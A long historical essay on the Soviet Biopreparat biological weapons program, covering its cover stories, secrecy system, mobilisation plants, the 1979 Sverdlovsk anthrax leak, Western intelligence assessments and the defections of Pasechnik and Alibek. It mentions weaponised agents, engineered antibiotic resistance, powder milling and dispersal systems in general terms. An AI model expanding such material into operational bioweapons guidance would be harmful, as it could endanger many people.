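Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and each Biopreparat institute had two. The first, the open legend, was that the institute did civilian research. About 15% of the work was civilian, and the institutes did it largely to support the story. Many Biopreparat facilities made veterinary products and medicines, and exported some of them.

The open legend was believable because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein. A new organisation with fermenters, vaccine specialists and a dull name didn't stand out. Its institutes also had real products to show visitors, and their staff could publish real scientific papers. This made the treaty's purpose test weak in practice, because any civilian work an inspector saw would have been genuine.

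The second, closed legend, meant for people who had learned too much to believe the first, was that the institute was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Officials called this work "the Fifth Problem". Defensive research is legal under the BWC, and it can involve the same organisms and many of the same experiments as weapons research. The story also explained the guards and the secrecy. It was easier to believe because Soviet scientists did work on defences, often in the same institutes that developed weapons.

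Both legends hid the offensive program, which required the "F" clearance. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 employees had it. Smithson describes four levels of access, because she divides the people who knew that the work was offensive into two groups. At the third level, scientists received an overview of some weapons projects. At the fourth, they learned about particular weapons and some of the connections between them. Scientists at every level signed promises of secrecy, and few ever knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

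The legends probably didn't fool most of the scientists for long. New recruits thought they had come to study how bacteria or viruses cause disease, but they noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings and found it odd that they were not allowed to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories. Domaradskij later scoffed that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Smithson describes a scientist who vomited within minutes of being admitted to the second level. The official explanation at that level was still defence, but he had evidently guessed that the real purpose was attack.

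But a cover story could be useful even to someone who didn't believe it. It gave scientists something to tell their families and colleagues, and perhaps themselves, and it let managers avoid admitting more than they wanted to. A scientist who suspected the truth but had never been told it officially also had little to reveal. He could describe his own experiments, which might look defensible, but not the weapon they contributed to.

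Scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes knew that the BWC existed, but Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about it. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect, but didn't print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks. A Biopreparat scientist who read *Pravda* could therefore know that his country had joined a treaty on biological weapons without knowing that the treaty made his work illegal.

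The scientists had an obvious reason to claim afterwards that they hadn't known the treaty's terms, and some of them may have learned the terms from the foreign journals they read. Still, the omission from *Pravda* suggests that the authorities didn't want Soviet citizens, including these scientists, to know them.

### How the state kept people quiet

The KGB had two departments inside each institute, called the First and the Second, which handled security, kept the documents and controlled all communications. They kept even the laboratory's written procedures, so a scientist who wanted to take evidence away would have had to get it from the KGB.

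The program used post office box numbers to hide its organisations. Biopreparat was Box A-1063, the 15th Directorate was Box A-1968 and the factory at Stepnogorsk was Box 2076. Some of the scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Politburo and Central Committee papers used the term "Special Problems" for the weapons, so a clerk handling these papers might not have known their subject.

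The state also rewarded weapons scientists with good pay, special shops and holidays, and gave the best of them awards and promotions. In return they worked long hours under constant surveillance, and only a trusted few could travel abroad. Some of the work was very dangerous. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Vector, pricked himself with a needle while working with the Marburg virus. He died because the institute had no supply of the treatment.

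Many of the scientists had moral objections, according to Smithson, but felt that they couldn't resign without severe consequences. They also had nobody to tell, because censors with offices in the Defence Ministry, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences reviewed everything before publication, and the parliament approved whatever the party put before it. In a country with a free press, any one of the program's 65,000 people could have exposed it. The Soviet authorities only had to stop them from leaving the country, and no senior scientist did so until 1989.

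Secrecy inside the government was nearly as strict. Kazakhstan had four important sites, but the local authorities knew little about what went on there because all four reported to Moscow. Moscow did not let Kazakh public representatives visit the test island until 1990, and the Russian military told later visitors that it had tested only defences there.

By 1990, only Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister Dmitri Yazov and the KGB chief Vladimir Kryuchkov reportedly knew everything about the program. This account is probably too simple, since senior officials of the Military-Industrial Commission must also have known a great deal. Smithson writes that Alibek, as Biopreparat's deputy chief, could see information about the entire program, but Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions or war plans. Alibek may well have known all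 about the laboratories and factories but much less about how the generals intended to use the weapons.

### Factories that waited for a war

The Soviet Union had mobilisation plants that could make biological weapons when a war was coming, so it didn't need to keep enormous stocks of them. The government began building microbiological factories of this kind at Berdsk and Omutninsk in the late 1950s, under Khrushchev, and Biopreparat took over both in 1974.

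Bozheyeva and colleagues count six mobilisation plants in the Biopreparat system, while Leitenberg counts seven or eight in the whole program. Both counts can be right, because the Ministry of Agriculture also had mobilisation plants. Officials kept the plants ready for what they called the "special time", meaning mobilisation for total war.

The plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, is the best documented because American specialists later helped to dismantle it. Construction began in 1982, seven years after the BWC took effect. Biopreparat built it behind Progress, an existing civilian biotechnology plant that supplied it with heat, electricity, trained staff and a cover story. The weapons plant, called the Scientific Experimental and Production Base, also did some civilian work on vaccines, medicines and herbicides.

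Alibek became director of the Stepnogorsk facility at the end of 1983. It took over much of the anthrax work of the military institute at Sverdlovsk, where an accident in 1979 had killed dozens of people. From 1984, specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk moved there. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, of whom around a hundred were researchers.

The plant covered about two square kilometres and had 25 buildings. Parts of it would have been very hard to explain as civilian, including a chamber for testing munitions on animals and lines for filling weapons in underground bunkers with concrete walls two metres thick. From outside, the bunkers looked like small grassy hills. The plant never ran at full scale, but Western experts estimated that it could make 300 tons of anthrax agent in ten months once Moscow gave the order.

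This arrangement had three advantages over a large stockpile. First, living agents deteriorate, some of them within a year, so a state that relied on stocks would have to keep replacing them. Second, it was easier to keep secret, because a factory that is idle or making something else may have several innocent explanations, unlike a bunker full of anthrax. Third, Article I of the treaty bans weapons, agents and means of delivery but doesn't mention factories. The Soviet Union still broke the treaty by developing and testing weapons and producing agents, but an accuser who found only an idle plant would have had to prove what it was for.

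Politburo discussions show that the leaders thought they would lose little by giving up the stockpiles. According to Leitenberg, they began to consider destroying them in November 1986 while keeping the rest of the program. The destruction apparently didn't start until late 1989. If the Soviet Union had destroyed only the stockpiles, it could have truthfully told foreign governments that it had no biological weapons in storage, while keeping the factories to replace them.

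Mobilisation plants needed time, so they suited a war that Soviet leaders could see coming months ahead. But according to Zilinskas, the General Staff around 1970 most feared a sudden nuclear exchange, in which the military would not have had ten months to make anthrax and the factory would probably have been destroyed. This may be one reason the military also kept some filled weapons and bulk agent.

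How much the program kept is uncertain. Smithson writes that some facilities produced agents continuously, including tons of smallpox and plague each year, but she adds that the CIA and the US Defense Department thought Alibek had exaggerated the quantities. American visitors to Stepnogorsk were astonished by how much the plant could have made. Both judgments could be right, because the visitors saw capacity and the disputed figures also concern output. Soviet managers in general were used to falsifying production records to meet their targets, so an honest witness who had seen the official numbers could still have been wrong.

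### What twenty years of work produced

In projects with codenames such as Bonfire, Factor and Hunter, scientists used genetics to try to make bacteria and viruses that would resist medicines, get past vaccines, survive better outside the body or cause symptoms that doctors wouldn't recognise. Some of this succeeded in laboratory and animal tests. Western scientists who visited the institutes after the Cold War were appalled by the aims but impressed by what their Soviet colleagues had managed with poor equipment.

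The Soviet scientists used new tools on problems that the American program had, at least in part, already pursued. Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of research could be seen in the American program before 1969, including the search for strains that resist antibiotics.

Counts of the agents that became usable weapons differ a little. Zaikov told Gorbachev in a memorandum of May 1990 that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had twelve "recipes", the Soviet term for finished agents, and the means to use them. The memorandum is misleading in other respects, but Zaikov had no obvious reason to overstate this number. Leitenberg counts thirteen agents that had been tested with their delivery systems by 1990. Zilinskas lists fifteen organisms, four of which attack only animals, for the program's second generation, which he dates from about 1972.

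Seven of the eleven diseases on the second-generation list for use against people had also been on the first-generation list, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and tularemia. The program added glanders, melioidosis, Legionnaires' disease and Marburg virus disease, and dropped typhus and botulinum toxin. All four additions occur in nature, so the longer list is not in itself evidence that genetic engineering had produced usable weapons.

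The stockpiles are better evidence, and they suggest that the program had not made weapons from genetically modified strains. Leitenberg found that in 1990 they still contained only conventional strains. Smithson, however, writes that the program had weaponised antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax and made about two tons of the resistant plague every year. Her account relies heavily on Alibek, and American agencies doubted the annual quantities, among other claims.

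Some of the disagreement may be about words. Scientists can develop a resistant strain by selection, without genetic engineering, and can test it as a weapon without the military ordering it in bulk. Leitenberg's conclusion on stockpiles seems safer, because he and Zilinskas compared the testimony of many former insiders. But neither had access to the Defence Ministry's records, which would be the best evidence of what was in the bunkers.

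Ovchinnikov had persuaded Brezhnev to expand the program for the sake of national defence. If Leitenberg is right, the expansion had added no genetically engineered weapon to the arsenal after almost twenty years. This was partly because it takes time to turn a laboratory result into something an army can store and use. The Defence Ministry had also never been very enthusiastic about the new methods. Some engineered agents were apparently ready for production by about 1990, but by then the leadership was under foreign pressure to end the program. In 1991 the economy collapsed and the money ran out.

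This makes the program look less successful than its reputation suggests, though not harmless. Conventional anthrax, plague and smallpox could have killed a very large number of people, and the Soviet Union had the factories to make them. The most novel part of the program, which most frightened Western governments when they learned of it, had progressed least towards military use.

Delivery lagged behind too. Apart from the disputed missiles, the military had only aircraft to carry the weapons, and the force assigned to use the spray tanks seems to have been about twenty Il-28s, a type of slow medium bomber dating from the late 1940s. They might have reached targets in Europe or China if the defences there were weak, but twenty bombers could have delivered only a small part of what the mobilisation plants could make.

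No one has found a plan for using the weapons. Smithson, relying on Alibek, describes a military doctrine that matched agents to targets, with contagious diseases for distant cities and mostly incapacitating ones for reinforcements and supply areas behind the front. Alibek and the general in charge of the 15th Directorate revised the list of agents and targets in 1989. Even if this account is accurate, we can't tell from such a list in what circumstances a Soviet leader would have ordered an attack, or what he would have hoped to gain from it.

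Zilinskas tried to work out how the Soviet Union would have used the weapons from what the scientists had heard from military colleagues. They said the General Staff imagined five kinds of war, from a sudden nuclear exchange to a local conflict with conventional weapons. The Soviet Union had developed no biological weapons for small units on the battlefield, so he considers only larger operations. He sees a possible role for the weapons in the three kinds of war that involved nuclear strikes. In the two larger ones, the targets would have been the survivors and, in a long war, the enemy's livestock and crops as well. In a war with limited nuclear strikes, he sees very good reasons to use the weapons behind the front, for instance to sicken the defenders of ports and airfields and capture the sites intact. In purely conventional wars, he thinks the Soviet Union probably would not have used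 them unless it was losing. These are conjectures, and he concedes that the procedure for using the weapons isn't obvious in any of the five.

In The Spectator (1993), a former Biopreparat director recalled that the organisation's council had also discussed having special forces or terrorists secretly release diseases in undeclared wars, attacks the Soviet Union could then deny. Smithson attributes a similar account to Pasechnik. A secret weapon suits this kind of attack because an outbreak can look natural. But sabotage would have needed very little agent, so it can't explain why the Soviet Union built factories able to make thousands of tons. Retaliation can't explain them either, unless the generals believed that the Americans still had biological weapons they could use first.

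## What foreign intelligence saw before 1989 and why it was not enough

Satellites could photograph the program's factories but not the work inside them. Émigrés could repeat what friends and relatives had told them, but hardly anyone who knew the purpose of the work could leave the country. Foreigners could read Soviet scientific journals, but there Biopreparat's staff published genuine civilian research.

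From evidence like this, US agencies could judge what the Soviet Union was capable of, and until about 1980 they rarely claimed more. The CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969) lists a new estimate of Soviet chemical and biological warfare "capabilities", which replaced estimates from 1963 and 1964. This was a modest claim, since any country with a vaccine industry and trained microbiologists has much of the capability needed for biological warfare. An earlier estimate for the years 1951 to 1954, *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW in the Event*, went further and called it "highly probable" that the Soviets had an extensive program, but at that time states could legally own biological weapons. After the BWC took effect in 1975, saying that Moscow had an offensive program meant accusing it of breaking a treaty, which required better evidence.

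Published science seldom provided proof of weapons work. In a later assessment, the CIA used open Soviet research on biotechnology, along with other evidence, to estimate that the Soviets might have tested prototype agents as early as 1981. It conceded that its data did not "incontrovertibly tie" the agents to the tests it knew about. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Soviet and later Russian scientists made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics. The scientists said they wanted doctors to be able to give the live vaccine and antibiotics together. This is a sensible medical aim, but the same method could produce a weapon that those antibiotics would not treat.

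### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. One of the army's main biological institutes stood in the south of the city, on a site called Compound 19. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, traces a similar account to former members of the Soviet program.

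The anthrax bacterium forms spores that can survive in soil for decades. People usually catch the disease through the skin, from infected animals or hides, and most of them recover. Anthrax that begins in the gut or lungs is much rarer and usually fatal without treatment. Dhawan and colleagues write that inhalation anthrax should make investigators suspect a deliberate cause, because natural cases almost always affect the skin.

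The first victims fell ill on 4 April, with fever, cough and difficulty breathing. Deaths occurred about three days after symptoms began, on average, and new cases kept appearing for nearly six weeks. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 10 or 11 April and brought most patients to a single hospital. Health workers buried the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime, in a separate part of a city cemetery. They also vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-affected district.

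Some of the other measures fit an outbreak caused by bad meat. Officials set up roadblocks to confiscate uninspected meat, and posters warned people not to buy it. But fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most of the patients lived, which makes more sense if somebody thought the spores had come through the air.

The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records, so for years outsiders could only guess at the number of deaths.

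| Deaths | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|
| 40–60 | A Soviet émigré, in a CIA report of October 1979 |
| About 1,000 | *Posev*, an émigré magazine in Frankfurt, January 1980 |
| 200 "official", up to 2,000 unofficial | A US Air Force summary, autumn 1980 |
| 64 | Soviet physicians, 1986–88 |
| 66 | An American and Russian field study, 1994 |
| About 105 | Witnesses cited by Dhawan and colleagues |

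The count of 66 deaths is the best documented. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, started from a list of 68 names that the Russian government used to compensate families. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. The list came from KGB records, which is a reason for suspicion, but it included 46 of the 48 people recorded as dead in hospital lists. If hundreds more had died, the hospital lists should have contained many more names missing from the KGB list. The true number may be somewhat higher than 66, but a thousand is very unlikely.

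### What the American agencies got right and wrong

In October 1979 the CIA reported the émigré's story, which put the deaths in May. It considered an accident one possible explanation, but judged the evidence too weak to blame the deaths on "unlawful storage of a BW agent". Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring. These showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. The agencies had collected this material months earlier, but did not see its importance until they had a place and an approximate date to check.

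By March 1980 the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents" and probably to weapons development or production, though it still couldn't confirm production. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed what was "probably pulmonary anthrax" to an accident at the military facility. This was a much stronger claim than "capable of", and it was correct.

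But several of the supporting details were wrong. Early reports wrongly described an explosion. The CIA believed the army had dealt with the outbreak almost alone and counted this as evidence of a weapons accident, but Meselson and colleagues later found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical response. The analysts also believed that inhaled anthrax killed people within days. To explain why deaths continued for weeks, they supposed that people had eaten meat from cattle infected by spores from the accident.

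The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped to end the American weapons program, to examine its evidence. Its analysts attributed the later deaths to infected meat, but he noticed that the reports contained no sign of the intestinal anthrax that eating it should have caused. He concluded that the sources, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, might not be reliable. He was right to see a problem, but it lay in the analysts' theory. The reports didn't mention intestinal anthrax because the victims had inhaled the spores.

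### The contaminated meat story

In mid-March 1980 the US Embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry what had happened. White House officials leaked the accusation to the press before the ministry answered, and some people thought this ended any chance of settling the matter quietly. A few days later the Soviet government replied that livestock had caught anthrax naturally and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. On 24 March the state news agency TASS published an article, "A Germ of Lying", accusing Washington of trying to cast doubt on the BWC and speed up the arms race.

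The State Department rejected the explanation and proposed confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists. Moscow provided little further information for years, and foreigners could not visit Sverdlovsk because it was a restricted military area. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal diplomatic protests. Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. In about 1982 US officials also set out the legal issues in bringing a formal charge, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation.

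After repeated requests to meet Soviet experts, Meselson spent three days in Moscow in August 1986 talking with four physicians who had worked on the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account. They said the wet summer of 1978 had left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. By their account, one 29-ton lot from a plant near Sverdlovsk contained anthrax spores. The plant had kept no records of sterilisation times, and its workers moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. The lot went on sale on 25 March and the first animal fell ill on 29 March.

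The physicians offered explanations for most of the facts that cast doubt on their account. About 30% of the patients worked at one ceramics factory south of Compound 19. The physicians said that the factory had received 15 cattle carcasses on 8 April and sold the meat to its workers, and that at least one of the animals had been infected. They said almost no children fell ill because families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and because schools served only inspected meat.

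In April 1988 three Soviet physicians, two of whom had met Meselson in Moscow, presented the same account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of the 96 cases they reported, 79 were intestinal and 17 were of the skin. All 64 deaths were from the intestinal form. They also showed autopsy photographs of intestinal bleeding. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent with what is known" about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

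Other scientists were persuaded to different degrees. Those who later joined Meselson's field study thought the visitors had made a plausible case but needed more evidence. The CIA was not persuaded at all, and in May 1988 it issued a report subtitled "The Deception Continues", which criticised, among other things, the claim that more men than women had died because men ate larger portions.

The meat story was hard to refute because much of it was true. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and the physicians counted 156 outbreaks there between 1949 and 1978. Soviet doctors had recorded 27 deaths from infected sausage in Yaroslavl in 1927. Sheep and cattle south of Sverdlovsk did die in April 1979. The photographs could also be genuine, because inhaled anthrax spreads through the blood and damages the intestines too. Like Biopreparat's "open legend" of civilian research, the story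 offered outsiders a false explanation for things they could see were real.

There were warning signs. Meselson's notes of the 1986 talks record that the lymph nodes around the victims' lungs were black and dead, as doctors would expect if the infection had begun in the lungs. But the nodes around the intestines looked the same, and the physicians told him the lungs were undamaged. When a questioner asked Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister, what the military facility was for, Burgasov referred him to the Defence Ministry. The Soviet government had by then declared to other parties to the BWC that the site was used to study how diseases spread but had no pathogens. Meselson wanted foreign scientists to visit it. Until they could, he had to rely on what some well-informed doctors told him, and he could not check whether they were telling him everything.

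### Yellow rain

A different accusation had made many scientists less willing to believe Washington. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union was supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia, who were spraying them on villages and resistance fighters. Refugees had described a yellow substance falling from the sky, so the charge became known as "yellow rain". In a February 1982 estimate, US intelligence judged Soviet involvement to be the hypothesis that best fitted the evidence and attributed thousands of deaths to the attacks. When the CIA estimated the consequences, it treated the treaty violation as settled because "the highest levels of the US Government" had decided that it had happened.

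Investigators never substantiated the charge. Meselson and other scientists examined the yellow spots and found they were pollen-filled droppings from wild bees. Nothing outsiders have since learned about the Soviet program suggests that it produced these toxins.

The US government had presented yellow rain and the Soviet weapons program as parts of one case. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a 1986 public booklet from the Defense Intelligence Agency, lists the offensive program and the toxins in Southeast Asia in one sentence of its opening paragraph as violations of the treaty. Critics then rejected both charges together. The Federation of American Scientists printed Meselson's 1988 article under an editorial that called the evidence for both "largely discredited".

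It was reasonable to trust the agencies less after such a mistake, but the evidence on Sverdlovsk came from satellites, intercepts and émigrés and didn't depend on the samples from Asia. It should have been judged separately, and many of the people best qualified to judge it didn't do that. The same 1986 booklet said that the Soviets were rapidly improving their weapons with new biotechnology, far beyond anything the treaty allowed. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American allegations of those years, which sounded exaggerated to many readers, understated the problem.

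### How much an outbreak should change an analyst's mind

Bayes' rule shows why the meat story was so useful to Moscow. To update the odds that a suspicion is true, the rule multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the suspicion were true than if it were false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a country has a secret weapons program. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A satellite then photographs a new fermentation plant. Countries with a weapons program build such plants, but so do countries that want antibiotics, so the plant is only 1.1 times as likely with a program as without one. The odds rise to 0.47, a probability of 32%.

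Now suppose the analyst instead learns of a cluster of inhalation anthrax cases downwind of a military laboratory, and that such a cluster is 20 times more likely if there is a weapons program than if there isn't. The odds of a program rise from 0.43 to 8.6, and the probability rises to 90%. To become equally confident from new plants alone, the analyst would need to see more than thirty, and each would have to be independent evidence. They wouldn't be, because a single decision to expand the drug industry could explain them all.

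A cover story reduces the ratio of 20 by giving the evidence another possible cause. Suppose the cluster would occur in 20 out of 1,000 countries with a program and 1 out of 1,000 without one. Suppose also that an outbreak from bad meat would occur near a suspect laboratory in 9 out of 1,000 countries of either kind. If outsiders cannot tell the two apart, the analyst knows only that there was an anthrax outbreak near a laboratory. This would happen in 29 out of 1,000 countries with a program and 10 out of 1,000 without one, so the ratio falls to 2.9.

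| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| New fermentation plant | 1.1 | 32% |
| Inhalation anthrax downwind of a laboratory | 20 | 90% |
| Anthrax near a laboratory; bad meat possible (9 in 1,000) | 2.9 | 55% |
| The same, with bad meat twice as common (18 in 1,000) | 2 | 46% |

In the last two rows, the meat story weakens the evidence even though the analyst doesn't believe it, because it might be true and nobody can check it. This is why it mattered that the KGB took the hospital records and that foreigners couldn't visit the city. An unreliable source also weakens the evidence, because an agency that makes mistakes may report a suspicious cluster whether or not one occurred. After yellow rain, scientists who distrusted the agencies had reason to use a lower ratio for Sverdlovsk even before they heard the meat story.

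### The victims and the wind

The meat story began to lose credibility inside the Soviet Union in 1990, when Russian newspapers interviewed Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted it. Hoffman's documents show that the defence minister was still insisting that January that there had been no accident. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, told President Bush that the accusation was correct. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause, but he gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee then said he doubted that the cause was military.

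Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The team included Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated the patients and was one of the four physicians at the 1986 talks. Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue from 42 autopsies, and Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that these showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

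The team then tried to find out where each victim had been. It interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, and compared their answers with gravestones, hospital lists and the compensation list. It knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. It mapped their probable daytime locations in the first week of April, and 57 fell within a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the other six, three had jobs that could have taken them into it, such as driving a truck.

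Five army reservists helped to establish the date of exposure. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday, 2 April, so the men could not have inhaled the spores there before then. The first patient fell ill two days later.

The team also obtained wind records from the city's airport. On 2 April the wind blew from the north-northwest, along the line of the strip, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It hardly ever blew from that direction during the rest of the month. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. The earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April. This removed important evidence for the meat story, because animals that fell ill at almost the same time as people were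 probably not the cause.

Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. The case is strong because the locations of the victims, the date, the animal cases and the autopsies each support it independently. Bad meat could have made people ill anywhere in the city where it was sold, so it does not explain why the cases lay downwind.

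Critics objected that most of the cases should have been right beside the source. The team answered with a standard model of how a cloud spreads. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40, but the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only four. Many cases at a factory nearly three kilometres away are therefore not surprising. Experiments on monkeys had also shown that spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, so a single release could explain why people were still dying in May.

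None of the patients the team recorded was younger than 24, and the researchers could not explain why. The meat story had included an explanation for this, but it was false.

### Sabotage, strains and the size of the leak

Some Russian officers never accepted the result. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, of the Defence Ministry, argued that scientists had found four different strains of anthrax in the victims and that a single military release would not contain so many. He added that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the compensation list included five residents of Compound 19. Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001), in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, claimed that saboteurs had caused the outbreak with strains from South Africa and North America.

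The argument about strains had some basis, because early genetic tests on the victims' tissue suggested several strains and placed most of the samples in a group common in western North America. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) used more precise markers and found one dominant strain, which belonged to a European and Asian group that shares an ancestor with the North American one.

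Sahl and colleagues then sequenced DNA from two victims' preserved tissue. Most of it was human and only about 1% matched the anthrax bacterium, but this was enough to cover 99% of a reference genome. They compared the Sverdlovsk strain with 193 others and found that its closest relatives were two Asian vaccine strains, one of them Russian. Neither sample contained a mixture of strains. They also looked for mutations that make anthrax resistant to antibiotics, and for the foreign genes that Soviet scientists are known to have inserted in other work. They found neither, and concluded that the strain looked like an ordinary wild one from Russia.

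Two tissue samples can't rule out every mixture, but they make the sabotage theory very hard to defend. They are also consistent with Leitenberg's finding that the Soviet stockpiles contained only conventional strains. Every country that made anthrax weapons before the 1970s used unmodified strains, so an unmodified strain doesn't show that the work was peaceful.

The map of anthrax cases and the genome of the strain could not show what Compound 19 was doing with the spores. Because the BWC allows defensive research, both sides argued about how much had escaped. The DIA estimated up to 10 kilograms of dry spores and a US Army report said tens of kilograms, amounts too large to be explained by vaccine testing. Meselson and colleagues calculated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

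Their lower figure depends on how much people vary in their resistance to anthrax. The team assumed that a dose of 8,000 spores kills half of those who inhale it. The largest set of monkey experiments suggested that susceptibility varies so widely that nine spores would kill the most vulnerable 2%. About 2% of the workers in the ceramics factory's pipe shop died, and a release of four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams, would have given each worker there a dose of about nine. If everyone were equally susceptible, and the lethal dose were higher, as other experiments suggested, the release would have had to be 150 times larger.

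William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" when they heard these estimates. But even if Meselson was right about the leak, it revealed little about how much anthrax the building held. A gram of spores could have escaped through a vent from a small defensive experiment or from a factory that made tons of them. Meselson and colleagues ended their paper by saying that the compound's activities "remain to be learned".

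## How defectors exposed the program

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France in October 1989, more than two years before Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992. The two men told Western governments that Biopreparat's facilities were used to develop biological weapons.

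### The director who stayed in the West

Pasechnik was a polymer scientist. In 1974 a general from the Defence Ministry offered him his own institute, with almost unlimited money for Western equipment and good staff. He expected to work on vaccines. The laboratory opened in 1981, and within about two years he understood that it belonged to a weapons program. He later told the British that thinking about the work kept him awake at night.

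Alibek and Handelman describe a different kind of unhappiness in Pasechnik. On a visit to Leningrad, Alibek found him depressed. Pasechnik was 51, would have to retire from the weapons program at 55, and wasn't sure he had accomplished what he wanted to. He could easily have left because of both his conscience and his career, though a defector has an obvious incentive to stress his conscience.

Alibek had approved Pasechnik's trip to France and then forgotten about it. On the Friday Pasechnik was due to fly home, a colleague found him fully dressed in his hotel bed, with cigarette butts all over the floor, although Pasechnik didn't smoke. Pasechnik hugged the colleague and used the Russian word for a final farewell. His wife waited for him at the Moscow airport. No other scientist or technician had defected in Biopreparat's fifteen years.

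His institute had built a mill that used a blast of air to grind dried agents into fine powder, and it was designing a cruise missile system that would drop canisters of agent over one target after another. Officials in Moscow took some comfort in knowing that he had never worked in weapons production, so much of what he could say about it was hearsay. But he knew what Biopreparat was for, which they had kept hidden until then.

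Christopher Davis, the main biological warfare analyst on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, helped to debrief Pasechnik. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalled that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's information, because it described a program that was at least partly strategic, meaning that it included weapons that could decide a whole war. These weapons were plague and smallpox, which would spread from person to person through an enemy's cities.

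British intelligence had firmly believed since the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a large secret program. Davis said its analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about the weapons. Over several months, Pasechnik supplied that detail and gave the analysts evidence to show their sceptics.

Yellow rain was only one reason so many people were sceptical. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) argues that Western governments stopped paying attention to biological weapons after the United States gave them up. They closed intelligence desks and let specialists retire, and in 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Many people assumed the Americans had abandoned the weapons because they didn't work, so the Russians would not want them either. Davis had lost these arguments for years, which may bias his account, but American agencies had reasoned in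 much the same way during the treaty talks.

### Checking what Pasechnik said

A defector depends on his hosts and has reason to tell them what interests them, so the two governments needed to check his story. They got the chance in January 1991, when Moscow let a joint British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites over two weeks: the Leningrad institute, Lyubuchany, Obolensk and Vector.

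Davis was on the team. The hosts filled the schedule with speeches, banned video and took any photographs themselves. They had been preparing for years. Alibek, who ran the preparations, writes that by 1988 Biopreparat had a manual of answers for staff to memorise, covering questions such as what a room was for and why it contained a particular machine. Staff also had to move the most suspicious equipment into hidden storage.

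At Obolensk, the visitors came to a large six-sided steel chamber. The light didn't work, so a colleague handed Davis a small torch. One of the hosts grabbed Davis's hand and wouldn't let go for several minutes, apparently because he thought the torch was a secret sampling device. Inside, the steel door was heavily dented, as if someone had set off small explosive charges to spread an agent. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it didn't fit.

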